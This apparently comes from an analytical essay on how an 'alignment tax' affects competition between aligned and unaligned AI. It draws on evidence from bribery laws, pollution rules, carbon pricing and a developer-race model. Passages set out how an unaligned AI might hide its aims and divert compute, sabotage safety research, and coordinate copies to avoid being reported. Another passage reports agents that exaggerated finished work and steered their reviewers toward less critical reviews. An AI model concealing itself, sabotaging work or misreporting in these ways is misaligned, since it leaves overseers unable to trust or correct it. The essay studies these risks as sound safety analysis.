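In 2024, Salib did not think GPT-4 was very good at machine-learning research. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments have since done such research, and Claude Sonnet 5 has trained a slightly more capable model to behave more safely. These systems were following instructions, so their work is weak evidence about what a system with its own aims would choose to do. Their work does fit Salib's expectation that AI would learn to improve other AI before anyone had solved alignment.

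Competition could also push an AI into improving itself despite the risk that its successor won't share its aim. Suppose it thinks it has a 5% chance of surviving and reaching its aim if it stays as it is, because people are hunting it and building better systems. A more capable successor would have a 50% chance of success, but only a 30% chance of sharing the original's aim. Building the successor gives the original's aim a 15% chance, so the gamble is worth taking.

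Salib answers that AI systems might handle this kind of pressure by coordinating better than people do. They could show one another their code, and exact copies could infer each other's plans. Very few systems might be able to improve themselves, which would also make agreement easier. He suggests that AI systems might even corrupt data, add bugs to code or produce false results to stop people from improving AI. Salib presents this as a possible protection for humanity, but in a contest over resources, such sabotage would also raise the aligned side's tax.

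### Cheap succession and indifferent AI

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the opposite view. Its page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will. They might learn to edit their own parameters, or design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand. If an AI could build a successor whose aims it could read and set directly, it would avoid the paperclip maker's problem.

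*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, gives another reason to think that succession could be easy. It argues that each generation only has to align a slightly more capable one, rather than a vastly more capable one, and that the labor available for checking grows with capability. AI systems may also find it easier than people do to interpret other AI systems, because they might "think" in the same language.

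The author also describes how an agent that can do 12 months' worth of research might train one that can do 24. It could run many copies of itself to grade the new agent's work, or test the new agent with forecasting questions about past events while withholding the answers. Both methods check how well the successor performs, but they aren't enough to show what it would do with more power, so an AI could get a very capable successor this way and still lose control of it.

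The reply is meant to be hopeful about humans and the AI systems they trust, but an unaligned AI could use the same methods. If the methods work for both sides, neither has much trouble aligning its successors, and the net gap between them depends on other costs.

A commenter on the reply doubted that small steps would be safe enough. If aims have a 98% chance of surviving each step, they have about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 50% chance of surviving 34. The commenter also argued that new abilities create new kinds of alignment problems, much as new software features create new security holes. For instance, preventing an AI from inventing facts may do little to stop it from flattering people.

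These odds matter a great deal to an AI that wants its own aims to prevail, but less to humans, whose share depends on how much unaligned AI holds in total. If the paperclip maker's successor destroys it and takes its metal, the unaligned side loses only what the fight destroyed. Failed succession slows the unaligned side if it leads to caution or wasteful conflict, or if people take advantage of the confusion.

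An AI that doesn't care what its successors value would spend no resources on aligning them. Its aims might reach only a few weeks ahead, or it might simply want more capable AI to exist. Salib's argument doesn't apply to such a system, because the AI he describes holds back only out of concern for its existing aims. An indifferent AI could keep growing even if its aims changed with every generation.

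### Conflict among AI instances

Many AI instances working at once need some way to stop one another from cheating. If they have different aims, each has to watch what the others do with shared money and computers, or bargain over how to divide them. If ten unaligned systems each spend 5% of their output guarding against the other nine, and that output would otherwise have gone into growth, M rises by about five points.

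Secrets are also harder to keep in a large group. If each instance that knows of a plan has an independent 1% chance of reporting it to people, a plan known to 100 instances has only a 37% chance of staying secret. In the comments on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, its author says from experience that systems that scheme only rarely will usually report on each other. However, exact copies don't decide independently, so if one keeps quiet, the others may well do so too.

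Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay, offers some evidence that AI systems are unreliable colleagues. Its author often ran Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects with little supervision. The agents exaggerated what they had done, and other agents believed them. Some write-ups convinced an AI reviewer that an agent had finished work it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Agents sometimes gave the reviewers they launched instructions that led to less critical reviews.

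AI supervisors also had less authority than people. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, an agent would often answer that it had no time, though it had no deadline, or that the missing part was a known limitation. AI reviewers often accepted these excuses. The agents responded much more readily when a human user merely hinted that something needed doing. An unaligned AI that relied on similar agents might therefore get much less work from them than it should for the resources it spent on them, though it might get better results by posing as a human user.

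Redwood Research's evidence comes mostly from one person's use of two models, on tasks harder than most people set. The author didn't think the agents had coherent aims or were sabotaging the work, so they were more like careless employees than rival factions, and humans who employ them suffer too. The author thought these faults did slightly more damage to safety research than to work on new capabilities, and expected the difference to grow. If so, the faults may raise T more than M.

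The problem may not last, either. The author gave about a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce this behaviour within a year on tasks about as hard for the AI as current ones, but thought something similar would very likely persist on work that is very difficult to check, where even human experts often disagree. Making a long-term plan to gain influence is work of this kind.

However, copies may share aims more fully than Salib expects. He notes that two systems would have no conflict if each counted every paperclip in the universe as a success, whoever made it. Training could produce aims closer to this if developers rewarded agents for their group's joint result. Salib's argument also contains a tension. He thinks AI systems could coordinate well enough to stop improvement everywhere, but systems that good at coordinating would lose little to monitoring and bargaining when they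 competed with humans.

### Hiding from people

An unaligned AI that people would shut down has to conceal its aims, its location or its wealth. It must spend effort on false records and on checking whether anyone suspects it. It also has to avoid useful actions that would attract attention. Building the chip factory that Salib describes, for example, would speed up the AI but involve so many visible steps that people might discover it.

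Hiding inside a company is even more restrictive. If an AI can divert 5% of its computing time without anyone noticing, it must use the other 95% for its employer, and what it produces in that time belongs to the aligned side. An escaped AI can keep all its output but has fewer places to spend it. If physical capital is worth $400 trillion, as in Forethought's example, an AI with 1% of it would have to hide $4 trillion in assets.

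An unaligned AI probably doesn't have to hide for the whole contest. Once it is strong enough to defend itself, it can stop hiding and grow at full speed, so concealment acts as a delay tax rather than a rate tax. If hiding kept the AI from growing while the aligned side doubled three times, the odds in the aligned side's favor would rise from 99 to 792, but they would stop rising once the AI stopped hiding.

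People might also be easy to fool. Redwood Research described agents that misled their user about unfinished work, though the author saw no clear intent to lie. The author thought AI systems were learning to make their work look good faster than they were learning to do it well, especially where the work is hard to check. An AI with hidden aims would also benefit from overseers who are easy to fool in this way.

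Humans also give something up when they force AI systems to hide. Suppose developers sacrifice three points of growth to keep their systems' reasoning readable and to monitor it, and unaligned systems lose two points because they have to conceal more. The unaligned systems' net advantage then grows by one point. The monitoring may still be worthwhile because it could catch an unaligned system before it acquires anything, but slowing unaligned systems wouldn't be enough to justify it.

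### Property and contracts without legal standing

Under current law, an AI system can't own a house or sue a customer who refuses to pay. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are by default the property of the companies that create them and have no rights or duties of their own. A contract between a person and an AI would be "unenforceable at best", and might be illegal if the contract went against the company's wishes.

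Insecure property can reduce growth a lot. Suppose an AI earns 20% a year, but police and dishonest partners take a tenth of its holdings each year. It then grows by only 8% a year, because 1.20 × 0.90 is 1.08, and M is about 58%. Even if they take only a hundredth, M is about 5.5%. Trading partners may also demand better terms from an AI that can't take them to court.

This argument is weak because an AI doesn't need legal rights if it can use somebody else's. A person or company could hold the AI's property and sign contracts for it in return for a fee. The AI would have to trust this partner, but it could divide its wealth among many partners and stop dealing with those who cheat. An AI without legal duties may also profit from methods that its law-abiding competitors can't use, and these profits could exceed what it loses to theft.

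Salib and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, are more concerned that the lack of rights leads to violence. They consider AI systems that have long-term goals and are misaligned to some degree. Salib explained in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that they don't mean systems that want the exact opposite of what people want. In the article's example, an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals. The owner would do better with a replacement that shares 80%, so it has a reason to shut the AI down or reprogram it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so the AI has a reason to strike first, and its owner knows this. Threatening to punish the AI has little effect, since it already expects to lose everything.

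According to Salib and Goldstein, this is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful harm). These rights would allow many small trades, each making both sides slightly richer, until the expected value of future trade exceeded what either could gain by force. Fines could also deter an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose.

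In the growth model, the drawback of such rights is that they would lower M, so the human share would fall faster in peacetime. Suppose T is 10% and the lack of rights lowers unaligned AI's growth rate by six percentage points. Suppose also that the chance of a war in which humans lose everything is 20% without rights and 10% with them. Together, the war risk and the growth gap give the following expected human shares.

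| | After 30 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No rights | 78% | 69% |
| Rights | 83% | 8% |

In this invented case, AI rights help in a short contest but are disastrous in a long one. The result could change if humans gained more from trade than unaligned AI did, or if they used the years of peace to reduce their own alignment tax. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, but think this is less likely than it may seem.

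### The copy that stays inside the company

Even a large M makes little difference if T is much larger. That could happen in Xu and Shulman's story if, as Kokotajlo feared, the company Alpha can't get its own copy of Alice to work for it, however much it spends. He thought the escaped copy would then probably win regardless of Alpha's resources.

Suppose Alpha starts with a 99-to-1 lead over the escaped Alice, but trouble with its own copy cuts its growth rate by 70%. If the escaped Alice grows at the full rate, it catches up after about 9.5 doubling times at that rate. Cutting its growth rate by 6% delays this only to about 10.4.

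Alpha has a little hope if Salib's argument about copies is right. If each copy of Alice cares only about its own success, the copy still inside Alpha has no special reason to help the one that escaped. It might work for Alpha in exchange for computing power or a promise not to replace it. But by Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, it would struggle to trust that promise, because Alpha could break it without legal consequences.

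### Selection for low internal costs

If unaligned systems differ in their costs, those with the lowest costs grow fastest and eventually hold most of the unaligned side's resources. Suppose ten systems start with equal shares of the unaligned 1%, with costs (M) ranging from 1% to 10%, while the aligned side has a 10% alignment tax. The average M, weighted by holdings, falls from 5.5% at the start to 3.9% after 30 doublings and 2% after 100. After 100 doublings, the system with the lowest cost holds half of all unaligned resources.

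The initial average implies that humans still have 81% after 100 doublings, but the correct figure is 49%. Even a high average M is therefore only weakly reassuring in a long contest, because one unusually efficient system can matter more than nine inefficient ones.

Selection would favour systems that don't care about their successors' aims, or whose copies all want the same thing. The arguments about internal costs apply least to these systems. An AI that paused to solve alignment, as Salib predicts, would fall behind one that didn't recognise the danger. The strength of this effect depends on how much unaligned systems vary. If nearly all of them came from one developer's model, they might share its weaknesses, and selection would have little variation to act on.

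People can select among aligned systems too, replacing an expensive design as soon as they find a cheaper one rather than waiting for it to fall behind over many doublings. But the cheapest design may be cheap because its developers left out a necessary check, and then whatever people entrust to it could end up under the control of unaligned AI.

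## Evidence from firms that carry ethical or regulatory costs

Competition between companies also rewards low costs, yet many companies survive for decades under laws or ethical rules that some of their rivals ignore. Economists have measured how much business, output or market value these companies lose as a result. The growth model needs figures like these, but they come from companies competing under conditions that an unaligned AI might escape.

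### Refusing to pay bribes

A company that won't pay bribes gives up a strategy that its rivals can still use. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 made it a crime to bribe foreign officials and, as Christensen, Maffett and Rauter explain in *Policeman for the World*, required companies to maintain internal controls. For about two decades afterward, American firms competed against companies whose home countries had no such law.

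Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, found that American business in countries where bribery was common fell sharply on four measures after the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Zeume (2016), in *Bribes and Firm Value*, lists these as direct investment, aircraft exports, joint ventures and the ratio of capital to labour. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies without making bribery much less important in foreign business. Their competitors presumably continued to pay bribes.

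Hines studied only American multinationals, however. *Corruption and Cross-Border Investment* notes that they may not be typical of foreign investors, because the US was long the only major investing country with such a law. That makes them a good example of one side bearing a cost alone. But without figures for their rivals, we can't tell how much of the lost business they gained. Comparing the years before and after 1977 could also confuse the law's effect with the effects of other changes in the same countries.

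*Does Anti-bribery Enforcement Deter Foreign Investment?* (Graham and Stroup, 2015) examines enforcement of the FCPA instead of the law itself. Graham and Stroup collected data on individual cases and compared changes in American investment in the countries concerned with changes elsewhere. After a case, American companies invested less in factories and other fixed capital in that country. The cause is again uncertain, since a bribery case may reveal that a country is a bad place to invest.

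### The UK Bribery Act

Zeume measured the effect of such a law on both the companies it restricted and their foreign competitors. On 25 March 2009 the British government put forward a draft of what became the Bribery Act 2010. Under the draft, companies could face unlimited fines, and a company could commit an offence merely by having no controls against bribery. The press had not reported the draft in advance, so share price movements around that day show what investors expected the restrictions to cost. Zeume studied 1,097 British and 9,457 foreign companies, and measured each one's exposure by the perceived corruption of the countries where it had subsidiaries.

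British companies that were one standard deviation more exposed than average had share-price returns 0.7% lower, a loss of $12.9 million for such a company. In Zeume's example, one standard deviation is the difference in exposure between a company with seven subsidiaries in Britain and a company with six in Britain and one in Russia.

Zeume looked at foreign companies that did not have to obey the Act because they had no British subsidiary, but that competed with a British company in the same industry and the same country outside the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). These competitors did 0.5% better than comparable foreign companies, and the gain was almost twice as large for those with headquarters outside the OECD.

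In data from 2007 to 2012, British companies' revenues outside the OECD also grew 12 percentage points more slowly than those of foreign companies, and the gap was wider in the most corrupt countries. British companies opened fewer new subsidiaries outside the OECD.

These losses might have come from the cost of the new controls or the fear of prosecution, rather than from losing the ability to bribe. Zeume answers that foreign companies with British operations also lost value if they were exposed to corrupt countries, although by his account the Act did not require them to install the controls. He adds that revenue growth slowed even in subsidiaries that stayed open, which higher legal costs alone should not have caused. This second answer is less convincing, because managers who fear prosecution may turn down honest contracts that look risky. The exact cause matters little for strategy-stealing,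 because the restricted firms still lost some of their business to competitors.

Sales and share prices suggest very different amounts of damage. If a 12-point gap in growth recurred every year, the ratio of British to foreign sales in these countries would halve in six or seven years. Investors seem to have expected much less damage to the companies as a whole. If a share's value comes from profits that grow forever, and investors require a return five percentage points above that growth rate, a permanent cut in growth of only 0.035 points a year would lower the share price by 0.7%. With a gap that small, the ratio would take about 2,000 years to halve.

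Investors may have already expected a law like the Act, since exposed companies had also lost value when earlier governments tried to pass one. The typical British company also did most of its business outside the places where the Act hurt it, and could leave those places. Humans could retreat in the same way only if an unaligned AI's advantage were confined to a small part of the economy, and they would be leaving that part to the AI.

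Kim, Rees and Sila (2020), in *Do Anti-Bribery Laws Reduce the Cost of Equity?*, found a benefit that partly offsets these losses. After the Act, investors demanded a significantly lower return from British companies with high exposure to bribery. These companies' internal controls improved, and their shares became easier to trade. Cheaper capital helps a company grow, so these companies may have regained some of the growth they lost because of the Act. If Zeume's results are also right, investors initially expected the lost business to matter more than these benefits.

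Bribery seems to pay even for many companies that get caught. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined all 143 American enforcement actions against listed companies for bribing foreign officials. They estimated that the projects obtained through bribery had a positive expected value on average, even after penalties, unless the company had also committed accounting fraud. Zeume cites another study of 166 prosecuted cases, in which each dollar of bribes brought in contracts worth $11 on average.

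Companies that are never caught paying bribes may differ from those that are. Bribes do not always help the companies that pay them, either. In survey data from Uganda, which Zeume also cites, companies that paid more in bribes grew more slowly, possibly because officials demanded the money and gave nothing extra in return.

### The American pause of 2025

The belief that bribery laws hurt a country's own companies has since changed American policy. In February 2025 President Trump signed the White House's *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), an order which states that officials had stretched the FCPA "beyond proper bounds". ABA Journal's *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law* reports that the attorney general had 180 days to write new guidelines prioritizing American competitiveness, and was to open no new cases during that time unless she made an exception.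 The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) said that national security depends on American companies "gaining strategic commercial advantages around the world".

In the guidelines, issued in June 2025, the Department of Justice told prosecutors to concentrate on cases that involve drug cartels, harm to identifiable American companies, national security or serious misconduct (McBride, *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*). WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counts seven actions by the department in 2025, only two of them against companies, and none by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. This was the lowest level of enforcement since the firm began counting in 2010.

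Some enforcement continued. The Department of Justice's list of corporate cases, last updated in July 2026, showed one for that year, and McBride notes that prosecutions of individuals continued. The SEC had still brought no new bribery cases in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), while the department was trying to drop some prosecutions begun under the previous administration. Nephew's *A Year Later* (2026) argues that the pause and staff cuts weakened American anti-corruption enforcement and leadership. Kozlov, in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2026), sees signs that Europe will uphold anti-corruption norms without the US.

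A fall in prosecutions does not show that American companies have won back any business. Bribery remains a crime and a later government could be stricter, so cautious companies have reason to keep their controls. The order is better evidence that a government may relax a rule it believes puts its own companies at a disadvantage, without waiting for proof that they have lost much business. Governments could relax rules that impose an alignment tax for the same reason.

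### Air-quality rules and factory productivity

Environmental rules make a factory spend money on things it can't sell. A machine that cleans exhaust gas counts as part of the factory's capital but adds nothing to its output. This lowers the factory's total factor productivity, which is its output relative to the labour, capital and materials it uses.

*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) estimates that stricter air pollution rules reduced polluting plants' productivity by 2.6%. The estimate uses nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of American plants between 1972 and 1993. The government classified each county as meeting or failing national standards for four air pollutants, and heavy polluters in failing counties faced much stricter rules. Greenstone and colleagues compared these plants with cleaner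 ones nearby and with similar plants in other counties, and followed individual plants as their county's status changed.

This estimate leaves out plants that closed. It also measures output by revenue, so a plant that raises its prices looks more productive than it is. Correcting for both problems increases the estimated loss to 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year.

Ready-mixed concrete plants show why prices matter. In counties that failed the standards, the plants' revenue relative to their inputs fell by only 0.6%, but they had raised prices by 2.7%. The amount of concrete they produced from the same inputs fell by 3.3%, though a difference of that size could have arisen by chance. If that figure is right, customers paid most of the cost.

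A company can protect itself by charging customers more, but humanity as a whole can't, because most of the customers are on the aligned side too. If aligned AI needs 5% more chips and electricity to do a job, higher prices don't recover those resources. The loss in physical output is therefore a better guide to an alignment tax than the companies' accounts, which can look healthy despite that loss.

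The effect also varied widely between industries. Productivity fell by about 17% in organic chemicals and 6.3% in nonferrous metals, but rose by 2.5% in pulp and paper. Most other industries showed no clear effect. The estimated overall decline also depends on the statistical controls, and reached 4.4% with the most detailed set even before the corrections. The correction for prices assumes that regulated plants pass on costs at the same rate as American manufacturers in general.

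Greenstone and colleagues found a lower level of productivity but did not test whether it led to slower growth. The effects did last, since the loss among the same plants rose from 1.7% to 3.1% when they also counted the two years after a county failed the standards. Such a loss acts as a rate tax if companies grow by reinvesting what they earn. The $21 billion was about 8% of what manufacturing profits would otherwise have been, assuming manufacturers bore the whole cost. The table applies three of these losses to humans who start with 99% of resources.

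| Size of the loss | Human share if it happens once | Share after 30 doublings if it slows growth | Share after 100 doublings if it slows growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8%, the average polluting plant | 99.0% | 97.3% | 78.0% |
| 8%, manufacturing profits | 98.9% | 94.9% | 27.9% |
| 17%, organic chemicals | 98.8% | 74.3% | 0.1% |

### Porter's claim that regulation can raise productivity

The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more productive, because they force managers to reorganize their operations more efficiently. This resembles the suggestion that the alignment tax is negative. Greenstone and colleagues found some support for Porter's argument. Plants that faced stricter rules on carbon monoxide became more productive, but this gain came from oil refineries, and the rules on sulphur dioxide reduced refineries' productivity by about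 as much.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, covers many more studies. It concludes that environmental rules lead companies to invent cleaner technologies, but that the benefits do not appear to outweigh what the rules cost those companies. In the short run, the rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity and affect where companies build plants, particularly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects are small compared with general trends in production.

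Porter's claim therefore seems to hold in some cases but not usually. The review's comparison with general trends is also less reassuring for AI than for factories, because growth that benefits both sides does not improve humanity's odds.

### Carbon prices

Carbon prices have done surprisingly little economic harm to the companies that pay them. The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, makes power stations and large factories hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers in the system with similar ones outside it. The regulated companies cut their emissions by 14% from 2005 to 2007 and by 16% from 2008 to 2012, with no detectable loss of output or jobs.

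Colmer and colleagues found that the companies invested in cleaner production, and saw no sign that they cut emissions by buying carbon-intensive parts from unregulated suppliers. In the model they use to explain this result, a company can pay a fixed cost to switch to equipment that uses less energy. The savings justify the switch only if there is a carbon price, but after switching, the company has lower running costs. The burden is then a level tax, which later savings may even repay.

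*The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system*, a study by Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, likewise reports that emissions fell by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 while regulated companies' revenues and fixed assets increased. It concludes that concerns about competitiveness had been "vastly overplayed".

That may be true of the system as it was then, but it cost manufacturers little. Permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007 and cost only €8 to €15 for most of the second phase, and companies got most of them free. Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) points out that until 2012, carbon-intensive industries received more free permits than they needed to cover their emissions. A company can sell its surplus permits, so it may profit from the system. Bruegel cites an estimate that 15 industries made windfall profits of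 €26 billion to €46 billion between 2008 and 2019.

Free permits still gave companies a reason to cut emissions, because each tonne they avoided left them with a permit to sell. Governments could therefore change what companies did without making them much poorer. A government might do the same with an alignment tax by paying developers to align their systems. But the aligned side as a whole would still bear the cost, and the payments would help it only if the cost were small or if other developers would otherwise have built unaligned AI.

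### Investors who refuse to own some companies

Investors can also bear ethical costs. In their 2009 paper *The Price of Sin*, Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that shares in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies returned roughly 3% a year more than shares in similar companies between 1965 and 2006. They suggested that many institutions avoid these shares, which keeps the price down and raises the return for anyone willing to buy. Buyers may also want compensation for the risk of lawsuits. Others have since argued that the returns were higher because the companies were more profitable than most.

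An investor who excludes such shares loses much less than 3% a year. If those shares make up 2% of the market and return three percentage points more than the rest, excluding them costs 0.06 points a year. At that rate, the investor's wealth would take over a thousand years to halve relative to that of someone who owned the whole market. The manager of Norway's state fund, whose exclusions include tobacco companies and some weapons makers, has reported a similar cost of a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. That figure depends on how the excluded companies performed, so it could have been a small gain in another period.

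The result depends heavily on how much the investor excludes. If half the market were off limits and returned three percentage points more a year than the rest, the investor would lose 1.5 points a year relative to the whole market, and their relative wealth would halve in about 46 years. Ethical investors are therefore a reassuring example only if the strategies that aligned AI rules out are also only a small part of what drives growth.

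### Why less productive companies survive

Companies in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that markets don't quickly eliminate the inefficient ones. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Such gaps tend to persist from year to year. An alignment tax of 10% looks small compared with them.

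Less productive plants close more often. In Greenstone and colleagues' data, 9.2% of the plants in the least productive tenth of an industry closed each year, almost three times the rate among the rest. A plant that faced this 9.2% risk every year would still have a 38% chance of surviving ten years. Stricter air-quality rules raised the yearly closure rate of polluting plants by only 0.4 percentage points, from an average of about 3.7%.

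Some inefficient plants survive because their products differ slightly from their competitors', perhaps only in location. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a builder may buy it from a mediocre plant nearby rather than an excellent one far away. Buyers also stay with suppliers they know, especially if switching would mean retraining staff or testing new parts.

Capital also moves slowly. An efficient company that wants its rival's customers has to raise money, find a site, build a plant and hire managers, and the new plant may not work as well as the old one. The rival can keep using machines it has already paid for, as long as sales cover its running costs. The rival can also buy better machines or hire away people who know how to run them.

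Survival is a weak test of strategy-stealing, though, because a small concrete plant may stay open for thirty years while the rest of the industry grows tenfold.

### From firms to AI systems

The studies of firms cover far less growth than the AI contest would involve. An industry that grew by 3% a year would have doubled only about once in the period Greenstone and colleagues studied. Over one doubling, a 10% rate tax lowers the odds by only 7%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between companies. These studies therefore can't rule out a tax that would end humans' majority after 66 doublings.

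AI systems can also copy themselves, whereas a factory can't copy the managers and habits that make it efficient. An unaligned system with lower costs could expand as fast as it acquired chips, so the slow movement of capital would protect the aligned side less. Copying would also help the aligned side, because developers who found a cheaper way to align a system could install it everywhere at once, while good management practices take years to spread between factories. But as long as an alignment tax remains, faster copying mostly helps the unaligned side.

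Technology sharing could favor either humans or an unaligned AI. Companies buy from the same equipment makers and hire one another's employees, which helps companies that are behind catch up. An unaligned AI that hid its methods would deny humans this help. But humans with 99% of resources would probably make most discoveries themselves, and could try to keep chips and software from a rival they had identified.

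Companies also need customers, and a small unaligned AI would too at first. This dependence favours humans only while they can recognize the AI and it can't yet supply itself.

Courts also protect inefficient companies in a way they might not protect humans from unaligned AI. A more productive rival can take a company's customers but can't lawfully take its factory, so the company usually declines slowly and its owners can sell what is left. An AI that could steal or sabotage without consequences might not need to outgrow its opponents to defeat them.

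Even for companies, the law often deters cheating only weakly. The one corporate case on the Department of Justice's list for 2026 concerned Scoular, whose customs brokers paid Mexican officials more than $400,000 to overlook problems with its shipments. McBride reports that the bribes saved the company more than $6.5 million, and that it agreed to a penalty of just over $10 million. If we take these round figures and ignore legal fees and reputational damage, the bribes had a positive expected return as long as the chance of punishment was below about 61%.

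An unaligned AI might be harder to catch than a company, since it could move between computers or leave a copy behind. Fines would also have little effect on a system that held its money under other people's names. But the penalty could be far more severe, because a company can keep trading after it pays a fine, whereas people who found an unaligned AI could try to delete every copy. Whether the harsher penalty helps humans depends mainly on how often they would find the AI.

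The restricted companies in these studies also had less power over the rules than humans would have at 99 to 1. British companies made up about a tenth of Zeume's sample, and many of their competitors were not subject to British law. Human governments could make rules for almost the whole economy, so they might be able to impose costs on a rival as well as bear their own.

But a British investor could protect herself against losses from the Bribery Act by buying shares in the foreign companies that gained from it, so that her wealth depended less on which companies won. Humans can't protect their influence over the future in the same way. They might own shares in a business that an unaligned AI runs, but the AI would have no reason to keep serving them once it could take control of the business.

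## Making every competitor pay the cost

A law against bribery stops hurting honest companies once all their competitors have to obey it. Humans could treat an alignment tax the same way, by imposing it on unaligned systems too. If unaligned systems lost as much growth as aligned ones, aligned systems would have no net disadvantage.

Christiano raised this possibility at the end of his post on strategy-stealing. He thought a large coalition of humans would not need to copy other groups' strategies, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". His suggestions of taxing savers and crushing the unscrupulous both rely on this power. He thought the strategy-stealing assumption would probably fail if people's scruples were strong and the majority could not agree to enforce them.

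### How much suppression would be enough

Suppose inspectors find and confiscate a fraction q of all unaligned holdings each time those holdings would otherwise double. The unaligned side then grows by a factor of 2 × (1 − q) instead of 2. Its growth matches that of an aligned side with a rate tax T when

1 − q = 2^(−T)

Inspectors need to find only 6.7% of unaligned holdings per doubling when T is 10%, but 29% when T is 50%. If the inspections slow the aligned side's growth enough to raise T from 10% to 12%, the 6.7% rises to 8%.

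These averages are less comforting if the unaligned side is a single system that inspectors either catch or miss. If they have a 6.7% chance of catching it during each doubling, it has a 1% chance of remaining uncaught for 66 doublings, by which time it would be as large as humanity. As with Taylor's theorem, humans do well on average but could still lose everything.

Inspectors also have to recognise unaligned systems. If the aligned side owns 99 times as much as the unaligned side, wrongly shutting down 1% of aligned holdings destroys about as much as the unaligned side owns. Repeating that mistake in every doubling would add about 1.4 points to the aligned side's rate tax. Confiscating people's property and giving it to others would be less wasteful, but it would make the inspections unpopular.

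Enforcement is harder if the minority can threaten to destroy things. Christiano imagined a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and the other 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy that strategy. If humans were the majority and gave in to an AI minority, they would keep 50% of the world instead of 99%. Refusing would be better on average if they thought the AI was less than about 49% likely to carry out its threat, and giving in might also encourage more threats. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem was.

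The majority must also agree to act, although each member would prefer someone else to pay. Suppose an inspection programme costs one unit and would bring 99 equal human groups a total benefit of ten units. Each group would gain only about a tenth of a unit, so none would pay for the programme alone.

How long humans have to reach agreement depends on the size of the tax. With a 10% rate tax, they could take 30 doublings to agree and lose little. If aligned systems couldn't grow at all, humans would have fewer than seven doublings before they lost their majority, and with it much of their power to make rules for everyone else.

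### A race between developers

Unaligned AI is easiest to stop before anyone builds it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why developers who want to avoid a disaster might still skimp on safety.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race and builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The enmity e is 0 if teams don't mind who wins, and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

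The value of µ determines how much carelessness helps. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops all precautions is certain to beat careful rivals. If µ is 10, dropping all precautions raises its chance of winning a two-team race only from 50% to about 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

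Suppose all teams start with the same s, and one lowers it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, because its own success replaces a rival's. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

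In the other two cases, either each team knows only its own capability or all the teams know one another's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
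| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

The risk falls when teams are less hostile to each other (lower e) and when skimping on safety helps them less (higher µ). It usually rises with the number of teams, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

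When every team's capability is known to all, the most capable team always wins, and it drops just enough precautions to stop the second from overtaking it. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams cut safety equally, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. In both cases, a rule forcing every team to take full precautions would leave each team's chance of winning unchanged and remove the risk of disaster.

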